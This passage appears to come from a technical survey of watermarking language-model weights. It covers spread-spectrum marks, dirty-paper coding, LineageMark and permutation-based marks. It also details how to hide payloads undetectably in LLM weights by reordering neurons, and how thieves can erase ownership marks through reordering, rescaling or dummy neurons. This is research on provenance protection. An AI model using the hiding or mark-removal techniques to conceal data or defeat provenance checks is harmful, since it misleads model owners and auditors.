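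| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,500 | 1.9 | 3% | 3σ |
| 23,000 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 | 1σ |
| 250,000 | 5.7 | 1 in 210 million | 0.3σ |
| 1,000,000 | 5.9 | 1 in 670 million | 0.15σ |

If R was large, fine-tuning alone could hardly have caused an error rate near 3%, because it would have had to move every weight by about three times the weights' spread, which would ruin the model. With around 2,500 carriers, 3% of the bits would be wrong before any fine-tuning. Brown and colleagues also found that the signal-to-noise ratio, the strength of the mark relative to the noise, changed very little during fine-tuning. A small R would fit both results, but so would a large R with error rates far below 3%.

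With a large R, the mark should also survive rounding, although they did not test this. In a layer with σ = 0.02 and 4-bit steps of 0.008, rounding adds a random error of about 0.0023 to each weight. The original weights already add noise of 0.02 per carrier to the blind reader's measurement, so rounding reduces the distance from zero only from 6 to 5.96 standard deviations. Fine-tuning that moves each weight at random by 0.002 would alone reduce it to 5.97.

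### The model's own weights as noise

These figures also show that the mark is wasteful, since nearly all of its strength goes into overcoming the original weights and very little into withstanding anything a recipient might do. If the owner subtracts the original weights before reading, the mark only has to overcome the later changes and the interference between bits.

Pagnotta, Hitaj and colleagues (2022), in *TATTOOED*, on which Brown and colleagues build, do subtract them. Their scheme adds random patterns to a finished network in the same way, and their reading formula for bit i is

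yᵢ = cᵢ · (W′ − W),

where cᵢ is the bit's row of multipliers, W′ the suspect weights and W the stored original. (They also mention the original weights as a cause of reading errors, which would be true only if the reader did not subtract them.) The owner tries out strengths between 0.0001 and 0.09 and picks one that leaves the network's performance intact.

Pagnotta and colleagues also use a different error-correcting code, a low-density parity-check (LDPC) code with as many check bits as message bits. Its decoder can use the size of each sum as well as its sign, so a sum barely above zero counts as weak evidence for a 1. This requires an estimate of the noise, which the owner gets by writing 200 known bits ahead of the message and measuring how much their sums vary. The decoder of Brown and colleagues receives only the signs, so it gives every bit the same weight, however close its sum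 is to zero.

### Costa's result

Even a blind reader need not lose capacity to the original weights. Costa (1983), in *Writing on dirty paper*, studied a sender whose signal X reaches the reader as

Y = X + S + Z.

S and Z are random disturbances that the reader doesn't know, but the sender knows S in advance. For a mark, X is the owner's change to a weight, S is the original weight and Z is any later change to the weight. The average squares of X, S and Z are P, Q and N.

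If the sender ignores S, it acts as additional noise, and the capacity in bits per weight is

½ log₂(1 + P/(Q + N)).

Costa proved that a sender who makes use of S can reach

½ log₂(1 + P/N).

Q no longer appears in the formula, so the capacity is the same as if the original weights were all zero, or as if the reader knew them too. TU Berlin's *Writing on Dirty Paper (Costa's Theorem)* compares this to writing on a page with ink stains. A writer who can see the stains can write around them, so even a reader who cannot tell the stains from the writing can read the message.

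Suppose the owner changes each weight by about 1% of σ, and later drift amounts to 0.5% of σ. In units of σ², the owner's changes have variance P = 0.0001, the original weights Q = 1 and the drift N = 0.000025. If the owner ignores the original weights, the capacity is about 0.00007 bits per weight. Costa's method raises it to ½ log₂ 5, or about 1.16 bits per weight, which is about 16,000 times as much. The next table keeps the changes at 1% of σ and varies the drift.

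| Later drift | Bits per weight, ignoring the original | Bits per weight, Costa's limit | Weights needed for 128 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% of σ | 0.000072 | 1.16 | 1.8 million or 111 |
| 2% of σ | 0.000072 | 0.16 | 1.8 million or 800 |
| 10% of σ | 0.000071 | 0.0072 | 1.8 million or 18,000 |
| 100% of σ | 0.000036 | 0.000072 | 3.5 million or 1.8 million |

The advantage is largest when the model hardly changes after marking. It is still a factor of 100 after ordinary fine-tuning, with a drift of perhaps 10%. It shrinks to a factor of two when the drift is as large as the weights, but the model would then be useless.

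Watermarking researchers began using Costa's result only in the late 1990s. Until then, according to *Asymptotically Optimum Universal One-Bit Watermarking for Gaussian Covertexts and Gaussian Attacks* (2008), they believed that interference from the marked material was unavoidable.

### Choosing the nearest of many targets

The obvious way to deal with S would be to cancel it, but TU Berlin points out that this takes a signal as strong as S itself. An owner who cancelled the original weights would be setting them to zero, which would destroy the layer. Costa's sender instead has a large pool of codewords for every message. The owner looks for one in the right pool that is already close to the weights, multiplied by a factor

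α = P/(P + N),

and moves the weights a little towards it. The reader finds the codeword that best fits the suspect weights and checks which pool it belongs to. With the numbers from the first row of the table, α is 0.8.

Costa's proof uses too many random codewords to search. In this example, each pool must hold about 2^(6.3 × 111), or 2⁷⁰⁰, codewords for 111 weights to ensure that one lies close enough to the weights. Practical schemes give the codewords a regular structure that makes the search easy. For example, *Wide spread spectrum watermarking with side information and interference cancellation* (2008) builds them from convolutional codes, whose check bits depend on a sliding window of message bits.

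The simplest structure is a row of evenly spaced targets, as in dither modulation. If σ is 0.02, let the targets for 0 be the multiples of 0.0007, and put a target for 1 halfway between each pair. The owner can then store a 1 in a weight of 0.0137 by lowering it to the target at 0.01365, or a 0 by raising it to the target at 0.0140. Over many weights, the typical change is 0.0002, or 1% of σ. A random drift of 0.5% of σ then causes errors in about 8% of the bits, which leaves 0.59 bits of information per weight. That is half of Costa's limit and about 8,000 times the capacity of a mark that ignores the original weights.

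With a drift of 10% of σ, these targets would be far too close together, so the owner applies the same idea to a secret sum over many weights. If 1,000 weights carry one bit and each changes by 1% of σ, a blind reader misreads about 0.6% of the bits. The reader would misread 38% if the owner instead added a fixed pattern of the same size without regard to the original weights.

An owner can also get part of the benefit with the plain sign rule by computing each sum before changing any weights. About half of the sums already have the right sign and need little or no change. Li and colleagues call this informed embedding, and they call the use of several possible targets per message informed coding. The table below compares the methods for one bit with 10,000 carriers, σ = 0.02 and a drift of 0.002 per weight. In each case, the owner makes the mark just strong enough for a margin of six standard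 deviations of the noise the reader faces with that method.

| How the owner writes | How the owner reads | Typical change per carrier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds a fixed pattern | Blind | 0.0012 |
| Computes the sum first, sign rule | Blind | 0.00022 |
| Computes the sum first, evenly spaced targets | Blind | 0.00014 |
| Adds a fixed pattern | With the original | 0.00012 |

The calculation leaves out interference between bits. Brown and colleagues use the method in the first row. If they computed the sums first, they could make changes about one fifth as large and still read the bits blind, with almost no extra computing time.

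Evenly spaced targets need slightly smaller changes than the sign rule, but the owner has to guess the size of the later drift. If the drift is three times as large as expected, the margin shrinks from six standard deviations to two. About 5% of the bits are then wrong, compared with about 2% under the sign rule, because a sum can drift past either edge of its band. At five times the expected drift, the error rates are about 23% for evenly spaced targets and 9% for the sign rule. Costa's theorem also assumes that the drift is random and unrelated to the mark, which would not be true of changes made by an attacker who knows the key.

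### LineageMark

Many open models are built by several groups in turn. One group releases a model, another fine-tunes it on medical texts and publishes the result, and a third continues from there. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) gives each contributor a separate mark in the same weights. Each contributor can later check for their mark with their own key, without the unmarked model or anyone else's key.

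LineageMark uses the sign rule and computes the sums before changing any weights. A hash of the key and a weight's position determines whether that weight takes part, which bit it serves and whether its multiplier is +1 or −1. For each bit, the contributor multiplies the participating weights in one of the model's weight matrices by their multipliers and adds up the products. If the sum is on the right side of zero by at least 0.5, nothing changes. Otherwise, the contributor divides the shortfall equally among the weights the method allows them to change. For example, if a sum is −0.3 and the bit should be 1, the shortfall is 0.8. With 8,000 weights to change, each one moves by 0.0001, up or down according to its multiplier.

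The contributor repeats the message in several matrices. To read a bit, LineageMark takes a vote among the matrices that carry it, weighting each matrix's vote by the size of its sum. This is the same as adding the sums and taking the sign of the total, so each bit effectively has one long sum that spans many layers.

### Are the carriers really stable?

The method restricts changes to what Zhang and colleagues call stable carriers. They run the model on sample texts and look for directions in each layer's signals that affect the loss a lot but change little under simulated compression. The simulation adds rounding noise, drops some signals, and squeezes the rest into fewer dimensions and back. They write the comparison as a ratio,

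uᵀFu / uᵀ(C + εI)u.

Here u is a direction, F measures how strongly the loss responds to it, and C measures how much compression disturbs it. The small term εI prevents division by zero. The method discards the directions with the very highest ratios, to avoid harming the model, and those with ratios below a tenth of the highest. It keeps 64 of the rest.

Each row of a weight matrix then gets a score χ for how much it contributes to these directions. Each weight's score is its absolute value times χ, and the contributor may change the 75% of weights in each row with the highest scores.

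As described, the analysis does not affect which weights are chosen. All the weights in a row share the same χ, so multiplying by it does not change their order within the row. The rule excludes the smallest quarter of the weights in each row, which the contributor could find by sorting. On OPT-1.3B, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, the analysis took 734 seconds, writing the mark took 42 and reading it took 39. Unless the software differs from the description, contributors could skip the analysis and get the same mark. The good results below are therefore evidence for the long sums and the margin, not for the search for stable directions.

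### Four marks in one model

Zhang and colleagues tested three models from the OPT family, with 125 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion weights. The original developer wrote a 32-bit mark into the model. Three more contributors then took turns fine-tuning all the weights on new data and adding their own 32-bit marks. The researchers ran this sequence separately with medical, legal and mathematical texts, and read every mark after every step. All the bits were correct each time, for all three models.

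They ran two other schemes through the same sequence on the smallest model. With EmMark, which moves integer weights by one step, each new mark was readable at first, but after fine-tuning the match was mostly between 37% and 66%, not much better than guessing. This is a hard test for EmMark, which was designed for quantised models whose weights stay fixed. ELLMark kept 75% to 94% of the bits in its older marks. But immediately after the contributor wrote the fourth mark, only 62.5% of its bits matched in two of the sequences, and 47% in the third.

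The marks did little measurable harm. The 125-million-weight model averaged 47.51% on three general tests before marking and 47.30% at the end of the medical sequence. Adding a mark never changed the average by more than 0.1 points. However, this model is so weak that damage would hardly have shown in its scores. Guessing would average about 42%, and on WinoGrande, one of the three tests, the unmarked model scored 50.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

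After testing four short marks, the researchers ran two more tests, one with twelve contributors who each wrote a mark and one with a single 512-bit mark. They read every bit correctly in both.

### Fine-tuning, rounding and pruning

Zhang and colleagues tested how much the marks withstand by altering the OPT-1.3B model that carried all four. The table shows the share of bits the team read correctly.

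| Change to the model | Bits read correctly |
| --- | --- |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 100% in all four marks |
| Rounding to 4 bits | Above 90% in each mark |
| Setting 20% or 40% of weights to zero at random | 100% in all four marks |
| Setting 60% of weights to zero at random | 84%, 100%, 100% and 97% |

The result for 4-bit rounding means that at most three of the 32 bits in any mark were wrong. This helps with tracing leaks, because people who pass on a model often round its weights to 4 bits first. LineageMark has no error-correcting code, but a modest one could repair those errors. The pruning result matters less, because removing 60% of the weights at random is likely to ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues do not report how the pruned model performed.

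Every mark also survived intact under five kinds of fine-tuning that train few parameters. Four of these could not have damaged the marks because they leave the weight matrices that hold them unchanged. Prefix-tuning, P-tuning and prompt tuning train additional inputs, and BitFit changes only the constants that a layer adds to its output. The fifth, LoRA, trains an adapter, which puts the mark at risk only if the user merges it into those matrices.

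Ordinary fine-tuning is a tougher test, and the result depends on the learning rate. The contributors in the main experiment used a rate of 0.000005. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues read all 32 bits correctly at rates up to 0.00001, but misread three at 0.0001, six at 0.001 and seven at 0.01. Brown and colleagues reported error rates below 3% at learning rates up to 0.001. The models and the amount of training differed, so the comparison does not show which mark is stronger.

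### What counts as a match

Zhang and colleagues accept a mark if at least 24 of its 32 bits (75%) match. They tried 50 wrong keys against each of the four marks, and one of the 200 attempts passed. This agrees with the binomial formula, which gives 0.35% per attempt. ELLMark accepted 176 of 200 wrong keys in the same test, so an ELLMark match would be almost no evidence of a model's origin.

A false-match rate of 0.35% is acceptable for checking one contributor's claim, but too high for searching through a list of suspects. With 100 innocent candidates, the chance that at least one matches is about 30%. If the threshold were 29 of 32 bits, a wrong key would pass only about once in 780,000 attempts. All four marks would still pass after 4-bit rounding, but one would fail after 60% pruning. The 512-bit test suggests that a 128-bit message would also fit, which would allow many more misread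 bits at a far lower risk of false accusation.

### Detection by someone without the key

Neither Brown and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether an outsider can detect their mark in a model or find the weights that hold it.

In the mark of Brown and colleagues, the squares of all the changes add up to 36 × 640 × σ², or about 23,000σ², whatever R is. If the model is Qwen2.5-1.5B, which they used to test other defences, the marked layer has about 13.8 million weights, and the mark raises their variance by roughly 0.17%. If the weights followed a bell curve and a tester knew its exact width, this rise would be clear, at 4.4 standard deviations. But a tester without the original could not distinguish so small a rise from ordinary differences between layers.

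The choice of R matters more for the extreme values. With 2,500 carriers, about 300 of them would lie more than five standard deviations from zero, while a bell curve would put only eight of the layer's 13.8 million weights there. Trained layers already have some extreme weights, but a tester could look for an excess by comparing the layer with its neighbours. With a million carriers, the typical change is only 0.15σ, and the mark adds almost nothing to the extremes. Using as many carriers as possible therefore helps hide the mark, and it also reduces the interference between bits.

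LineageMark's changes are probably too small to show in a histogram, but in an open chain of models an outsider may be able to find them by comparing a marked model with the previous one. In the experiments, the original developer's mark was added to an OPT model that anyone can download unmarked. Subtracting one file from the other would show exactly which weights had changed, and the outsider could undo the mark by restoring the old values. The differences would also fall into groups, because all the weights that serve the same bit in the same matrix move by the same distance. Later contributors have some protection because they fine-tune the model before marking it and publish only the marked version, so the differences between their model and the previous one combine the mark with the effects of training.

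## Storing the message in the order of the neurons

An owner can also mark a model without changing the value of any weight. The neurons in a layer have no natural order, so the owner can encode the message by rearranging them along with their connections.

### Reordering four neurons

Consider a network with two inputs, four neurons and one output. Each neuron multiplies the inputs by its two incoming weights and adds the results. It passes on the sum if this is positive and a zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The output adds up the four signals, each multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. With 1 and 2 as the inputs, the calculation is:

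| Neuron | Incoming weights | Signal | Outgoing weight | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −0.4, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.5, −0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 | −0.35 |
| D | 0.8, 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.24 |

The output is 0.45. If the owner stores the neurons in the order B, D, A, C and moves each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights with it, the network adds the same four contributions in a different order and gets 0.45 again. The reordering also leaves the output unchanged for any other inputs.

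In matrix form, let W₁ hold the incoming weights, W₂ the outgoing ones, and let P be the matrix that puts the neurons in their new order. The owner stores PW₁ and W₂Pᵀ, where Pᵀ reverses the reordering. The output for an input x is then

W₂Pᵀ ReLU(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP ReLU(W₁x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x).

The first step works because ReLU treats each neuron separately.

### One shared order and many private ones

Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers*, used this freedom to mark the transformers behind language models. A transformer represents each word fragment as a list of numbers (4,096 in the language model Mistral 7B). Each layer has an attention block, which combines information from different word fragments, and a feed-forward block, which processes each fragment separately. Each block takes the list as input and adds its result to it.

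All the layers work on the same list, so they must use the same order for its entries. The owner can choose any order but must apply it to every matrix that reads from the list or writes to it, including the table that turns word fragments into lists and the one that turns the final list into a prediction. *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models* (Wood and Stringer, 2026) proves that the model's output then stays the same in exact arithmetic, and that this one choice of order rearranges every weight matrix in a standard transformer.

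Each feed-forward block also has its own neurons (14,336 in Mistral 7B). No other block uses them directly, so the owner can choose a separate order for each block's neurons, as in the four-neuron network.

### Turning a message into an order

To read a message from the order alone, the reader needs a fixed order to compare it with. Wood and Stringer calculate this canonical order from the weights themselves. They sort each neuron's weights by value and rank the neurons by their smallest weight, using the next smallest to break ties. In the example, the smallest incoming weights are −0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, so the canonical order is A, B, C, D. Because they sort each neuron's weights first, the order of the inputs doesn't affect the result, and the owner can set the shared order and the private ones independently.

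Four neurons, A, B, C and D, have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders. The owner lists these alphabetically, from ABCD to DCBA, and assigns the sixteen 4-bit messages, from 0000 to 1111, to the first sixteen. The message 1010 is the binary number for 10, and because the messages start at zero, it is assigned to the eleventh order. Six orders begin with A, so the eleventh is the fifth of those that begin with B. The first two of these continue with A and the next two with C, so the fifth continues with D and is BDAC.

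The reader works backwards. Sorting the weights shows which neuron is A, which is B and so on, and the file lists them as B, D, A, C. Ten orders come before this one in the list, and 10 in binary is 1010. (Wood and Stringer number the orders in a different sequence that is faster to compute, but the principle is the same.)

With n neurons there are n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orders, which can hold log₂ n! bits, rounded down. For large n,

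log₂ n! ≈ n log₂ n − 1.443n + ½ log₂(2πn).

For n = 4,096 this gives 49,152 − 5,909 + 7, or 43,250 bits. Just 35 neurons have enough orders for a 128-bit fingerprint.

Wood and Stringer calculated how much several language models can hold:

| Model | Neurons per block | Blocks | Bits in shared order | Bits in private orders | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama | 5,632 | 22 | 19,580 | 1,365,166 | 173 kilobytes |
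| Mistral 7B | 14,336 | 32 | 43,250 | 5,672,544 | 714 kilobytes |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2,880 | 768 | 28,948 | 22,232,064 | 2.8 megabytes |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28,672 | 80 | 94,685 | 30,656,000 | 3.8 megabytes |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53,248 | 126 | 205,747 | 95,659,830 | 12.0 megabytes |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2,880 | 4,608 | 28,948 | 133,392,384 | 16.7 megabytes |

The two GPT-OSS models hold so much because they are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many small feed-forward blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them at a time. The neurons in each expert can be ordered independently, so every expert adds room for more bits.

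Wood and Stringer tested the calculation by filling Mistral 7B with an animated picture, padded to 714,470 bytes, and recovered it perfectly. This is a large payload for a fingerprint, but it is only about one bit for every 1,250 weights. Replacing the last bit of each weight would store over a thousand times as much.

### Why rounding changes the output a little

Reordering the neurons can change the output, but only because computers round numbers as they add them. In the bfloat16 format, the next number above 1 is 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.003 to 1, the result rounds back to 1, and adding another 0.003 still leaves 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.006, and 1.006 rounds up to 1.0078.

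Wood and Stringer measured the effect of reordering by running the original and reordered models on 500 sentences from Wikipedia articles. For comparison, they also ran versions quantised to 8 bits by two common methods, Q8_0 and LLM.int8(). The table gives the KL divergence between the original and altered models' predictions, and how often both models ranked the same word fragment as most likely to come next. For reordering, it shows the worst of five random trials.

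| Model | Change | KL divergence | Same first choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TinyLlama | Reordering | 0.0006 | 98.7% |
| | 8-bit, Q8_0 | 0.0021 | 97.6% |
| | 8-bit, LLM.int8() | 0.0163 | 93.2% |
| Mistral 7B | Reordering | 0.0019 | 98.6% |
| | 8-bit, Q8_0 | 0.0010 | 98.4% |
| | 8-bit, LLM.int8() | 0.0094 | 94.9% |

In TinyLlama, reordering changed the output less than either kind of quantisation. In Mistral 7B, it changed the first choice slightly less often than Q8_0 did, but the divergence was almost twice as large. Many people already accept changes of this size in exchange for a smaller file, so reordering does little harm. Storing the full picture in Mistral 7B kept the changes in the same range, with a divergence of 0.0019 and the same first choice 98.7% of the time.

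They also ran TinyLlama with 32-bit numbers. The divergence fell from 0.0005 to 0.00000000006, which confirms that rounding causes the difference.

### Small changes to the weights scramble the canonical order

Wood and Stringer say that their message does not survive quantisation or pruning. For example, if a recipient rounds the weights of the four-neuron network to multiples of 0.5, neuron A's incoming weights become −0.5 and 0.5, and neuron B's become 0.5 and −0.5. Sorting each neuron's weights then gives the same list for both, so the reader can no longer tell which neuron is A.

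Fine-tuning should do similar damage. Among 14,336 neurons, many have almost the same smallest weight, so a random drift of 0.002 per weight would change most of the ranking. The reader would then mislabel most neurons and decode a completely different number. Wood and Stringer suggest that a sorting rule less sensitive to small changes might help, but leave this to future work.

An owner who keeps the unmarked model can avoid the problem by using the order of its neurons as the reference. A neuron in Mistral 7B has 4,096 weights in each of its two sets of incoming connections. If a typical weight is 0.02 and fine-tuning moves each one by about 0.002, a neuron's weights in one set end up a distance of 0.13 from their original values, compared with about 1.8 from those of an unrelated neuron. The owner can therefore match each neuron to its original with almost no risk of error.

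### Decoding with the original

Fernandez and colleagues use the original in this way, but they consider only 256 orders for each set of neurons, so each choice stores one byte. To read a byte, the owner applies all 256 orders to the original matrix and picks the result closest to the suspect matrix. This uses only 8 of the roughly 177,000 bits that the order of a Mistral 7B block could hold, but 32 layers with two bytes each provide 512 bits.

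They tested this on the 7-billion-weight version of LLaMA, where they reordered the feed-forward neurons and the attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block. They also used two other changes that leave the output the same:

- **Rotation.** To decide how strongly one word fragment should influence another, an attention head multiplies the entries of two lists, the query and the key, and adds up the products. Rotating both lists by the same angle leaves the total unchanged. For example, (1, 2) and (3, 1) give 3 + 2 = 5. After a quarter turn they become (−2, 1) and (−1, 3), which give 2 + 3 = 5. LLaMA already uses rotations to encode word positions, so the owner can only rotate entries in pairs, by the same angles in the query and key weights.
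- **Rescaling.** Before each block, the model multiplies every entry of its list by a stored factor. The owner can double a factor and halve the weights that receive that entry.

The table shows how many message bytes were read correctly after different changes to the model, and how often marking alone changed the predicted word fragment.

| Method | Bytes | Rounding to 3 bits | Removing the smallest 50% of weights | Fine-tuning | Predictions changed by marking |
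| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reordering | 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.20% |
| Rotation | 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.18% |
| Rescaling | 64 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.24% |
| All three | 160 | 99.4% | 100% | 100% | 1.77% |

(They fine-tuned only one model per method. The other results are averages over 100 marked models.)

At least 99.6% of the bytes were still correct after adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1.0, which is many times the size of a typical weight and would ruin any language model. The mark survives because reordering moves nearly every weight in a matrix to a new place, so the 256 candidates look as different from each other as unrelated matrices. A mark that adds changes to the weights has to keep them small to protect the model's performance, while reordering can move the weights as far as the owner likes.

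The owner needs only a fraction of the bytes to identify a recipient. If each recipient has a random 64-byte identifier, a reading matches a given recipient's identifier in at least 8 bytes by chance about twice in ten billion readings. With 10,000 recipients, the probability of a chance match with any of them is about two in a million.

Marking by reordering took 3.5 seconds for the 7-billion-weight model and 37 seconds for a 70-billion-weight one, without a graphics processor. Reading the message from the complete matrices takes about 20 minutes. Fernandez and colleagues can cut this to seconds by comparing only part of each matrix. With this shortcut, they recovered only 72% of the reordering bytes after the weights were rounded to 3 bits, but that is still far more than they need to identify the recipient.

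### Perfect secrecy in Cachin's sense

Reordering the neurons does not change the histogram of a layer's weights, so the statistical tests that detect other marks do not detect this one. To detect it, an observer would have to notice something unusual about the order.

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) defines secrecy by the KL divergence, in bits, between the distribution of objects without a hidden message and the distribution of objects with one. A method is perfectly secure if the divergence is zero and ε-secure if it is at most ε. Cachin proves that if a method is ε-secure, an observer who never mistakes an unmarked object for a marked one must miss a marked one with a probability of at least 2^(−ε), which is 93% for ε = 0.1 and 100% for ε = 0.

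Suppose each of the 24 orders of four neurons has probability 1/24 in an unmarked network. A marked network with a random 4-bit message has one of orders 1 to 16, each with probability 1/16, and never one of orders 17 to 24. An observer who knows the canonical order and sees DABC, which is order 19, therefore knows that there is no message. The divergence contains the ratio P/Q, and Q is zero for eight orders that occur in unmarked networks, so D is infinite and the method is not ε-secure for any ε.

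In this small example, the observer still learns little from a marked network. If half of all networks are marked, seeing one of the first sixteen orders raises the probability of a mark only from 50% to 60%. A mark is much easier to detect in a real model, because each block provides another test. The 14,336 neurons of a Mistral 7B block have about 2^177,267.99 orders, and a 177,267-bit message uses only half of them. About one unmarked model in 3.7 billion would have an order from the used half in all 32 blocks. If the owner fills every block and the canonical order is public, anyone can therefore detect the mark with near certainty.

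Wood and Stringer solve this by keeping the canonical order secret. The owner sorts the neurons by a code calculated from their weights and a key. Someone without the key can see that the file lists the neurons as B, D, A, C, but cannot tell whether that is order 11 or order 19. The scheme is not strictly perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, although Wood and Stringer say it is. Cachin's definition allows an observer who can try every key, but trying every 128-bit key is infeasible in practice.

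For a short fingerprint, the owner can also close the gap without a secret order, by choosing at random among the orders that encode the message. Four neurons have 24 orders, three for each of the eight 3-bit messages. If all messages are equally likely and the owner picks one of the three orders at random, all 24 are equally likely too. A 128-bit fingerprint in a Mistral 7B block leaves about 2^177,140 orders for each message, so the remaining unevenness is negligible.

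Cachin warns that such results are only as good as the assumptions about unmarked objects. For example, an encrypted message is perfectly hidden among random bits, but no prison warden would let prisoners send each other random bits. For neurons, the assumption that all orders are equally likely seems reasonable, because training usually starts from independent random weights and treats all the neurons in a block alike. The assumption would fail if the developer had sorted the neurons, for instance by importance before removing some of them.

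Someone who has the original model can still detect the mark, because comparing a single row of weights is enough to see that the neurons have moved.

### Reordering as an attack

A recipient can reorder neurons as easily as an owner can. This disrupts any mark that the owner reads from fixed positions, whether it consists of replaced low bits, secret sums or frozen carriers. The marked weights are still in the file, but the key now points to other weights, so the reader gets about half the bits wrong.

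Wood and Stringer erase hidden messages by randomly reordering items so that none keeps its old place. An ordinary random order leaves one item in place on average, which can matter when there are few items. Wood and Stringer hid messages in TinyLlama in several ways, including low-bit replacement, signs and small patterns spread over many weights. Their reordering made all of the messages unreadable in every trial. NeuPerm, an earlier tool by Gilkarov and Dubin, reorders neurons only within blocks. It did not affect the table of word fragments, and up to 23% of the messages in the attention weights survived. TinyLlama has only four groups of attention heads per layer, so a random order often left some of them in place.

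*HufuNet* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a related attack, in which the thief multiplies a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. In the four-neuron network, the thief could double neuron D's incoming weights to 1.6 and 0.4 and halve its outgoing weight to 0.1. D's signal would double to 2.4, but its contribution would still be 0.24. The attack changes the sizes of the weights but not their signs.

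In most current language models, a thief can change the signs too. Each feed-forward neuron in these models has two sets of incoming weights and multiplies the two results together, applying a function such as ReLU to only one of them. Reversing every sign in the other set and in the neuron's outgoing weights leaves the output the same. If a thief does this to a random half of the neurons, a mark that depends on those signs becomes unreadable.

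### Adding neurons that do nothing

In *Rethinking White-Box Watermarks on Deep Learning Models under Neural Structural Obfuscation*, Yan, Pan and colleagues (2023) went further by adding "dummy neurons", which have no effect on the output. The table applies their three ways of adding these neurons to the four-neuron network.

| Method | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Zero | Add a neuron with an outgoing weight of 0 |
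| Clique | Add two neurons with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights of 0.4 and −0.4 |
| Split | Replace D with two copies whose outgoing weights are 0.5 and −0.3, which add up to D's 0.2 |

An owner can easily spot added neurons with zero weights. The other two kinds have ordinary-looking weights, and the attacker makes these neurons harder to find by rescaling them and shuffling them among the real ones. The attack needs no training, data or knowledge of the mark, but the extra neurons make the model somewhat larger and slower.

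Yan and colleagues tested the attack on nine published schemes for marking a network's weights or internal signals, including Uchida's secret sums and RIGA. The networks performed exactly as well as before. Most of the reading programs could no longer run, because they worked only on a layer of a certain size. Yan and colleagues then added a step that removed the neurons with the smallest weights until the layer was the right size again. Even so, most of the marks became unreadable after the attacker added fewer than 5% more neurons. One scheme, which stores a QR code in the pattern of removed weights, held up well once its reading program could handle the change in size.

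### Putting the neurons back in place

The reordered marks are still in the weights, so the owner can recover them by putting the neurons back in their original places. *Fostering the Robustness of White-Box Deep Neural Network Watermarks by Neuron Alignment* (Li, Wang and Zhu, 2021) describes a way to do this without comparing weights. Before releasing the model, the owner creates 160 inputs that make each neuron in the marked layer respond with a value near 0 or 2.5. Each neuron's 160 responses form a code that identifies it. To read a mark, the owner runs these inputs through the suspect model and sorts the neurons by their codes.

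The codes are long so that the owner can still recognise a neuron when some responses have changed. Li, Wang and Zhu calculate that 64 codes of this length can tolerate 65 wrong bits each, but their formula gives only an upper limit. By the Plotkin bound, no set of 64 such codes can guarantee correcting more than 40 wrong bits per code. The owner can often still recognise a neuron with more wrong bits than that if the errors occur at random.

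They tested four marking schemes in ResNet-18, an image network. After an attacker reordered the neurons, none of the marks could be verified. With alignment, verification succeeded in 95% to 99% of cases. The rate was 75% to 90% if the attacker also fine-tuned the model, and 74% to 84% if the attacker also pruned it. These results required special inputs that the owner prepared with fine-tuned and pruned versions of the model in mind. With simpler inputs, the rate for Uchida's scheme was only 69% after fine-tuning and 54% after pruning.

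Dummy neurons make alignment harder. Yan and colleagues tried merging neurons in the same layer whose incoming weights were proportional, then removing any merged neuron whose outgoing weights cancelled out. This removes all the dummies if the owner works from the first layer to the last. But more than half of the message bits were still wrong, because the owner did not know how the attacker had rescaled the weights. Yan and colleagues concluded that an owner needs the original model to restore the order and scale.

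In *Why Neural Structural Obfuscation Can't Kill White-Box Watermarks for Good!*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) find dummy neurons by their behaviour. They run sample inputs through the network, group neurons whose signals rise and fall in proportion, and add up each group's outgoing weights after allowing for differences in scale. They delete the group if the total is close to zero and otherwise replace it with one neuron. They then adjust every layer that receives these signals. They report complete recovery for nine marking schemes in four types of image network, all trained on handwritten digits.

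Jiang and colleagues say their method does not need the original model, but their strictest test compares the repaired weights with the original and accepts them even if the neurons are in a different order. An owner whose mark depends on the neurons' positions would still have to restore the order, using either the original or identifying inputs. The method also cannot carry its changes through attention blocks and some normalisation layers, so it would need more work before it could repair a language model.

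An owner who has the original language model can undo the reordering in two steps. First, the owner can find the new shared order by matching the columns of the table of word fragments to the original's columns. This is possible because the table has a row for each fragment, and the model's vocabulary fixes the order of the rows. The owner can then reverse the shared order and match the neurons in each feed-forward block. If neurons have been rescaled, the owner can compare the proportions of their weights and ignore overall size and sign.

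Another approach stores the mark in something these changes do not affect. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the product of the query and key matrices, which stays the same when someone rotates both. The owner still has to restore the order of the matrix before reading the mark.

### A message in the order is lost for good

Alignment can't recover a message stored in the order of the neurons. If the owner arranges four neurons as BDAC and a thief then shuffles them randomly, all 24 orders are equally likely, whatever the message was. Matching the neurons to the original shows only the thief's order.

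Wood and Stringer confirmed this in Mistral 7B, where reordering the neurons erased the picture they had stored. The thief has to reorder every set of neurons that carries part of the message, because changing only the shared order would leave the private orders intact. After complete reordering, the model's first choice still agreed with that of the unmarked model 98.8% of the time. If capacity means the information that survives an attack with a limited loss of performance, the order has zero capacity once the limit allows for these rounding errors.

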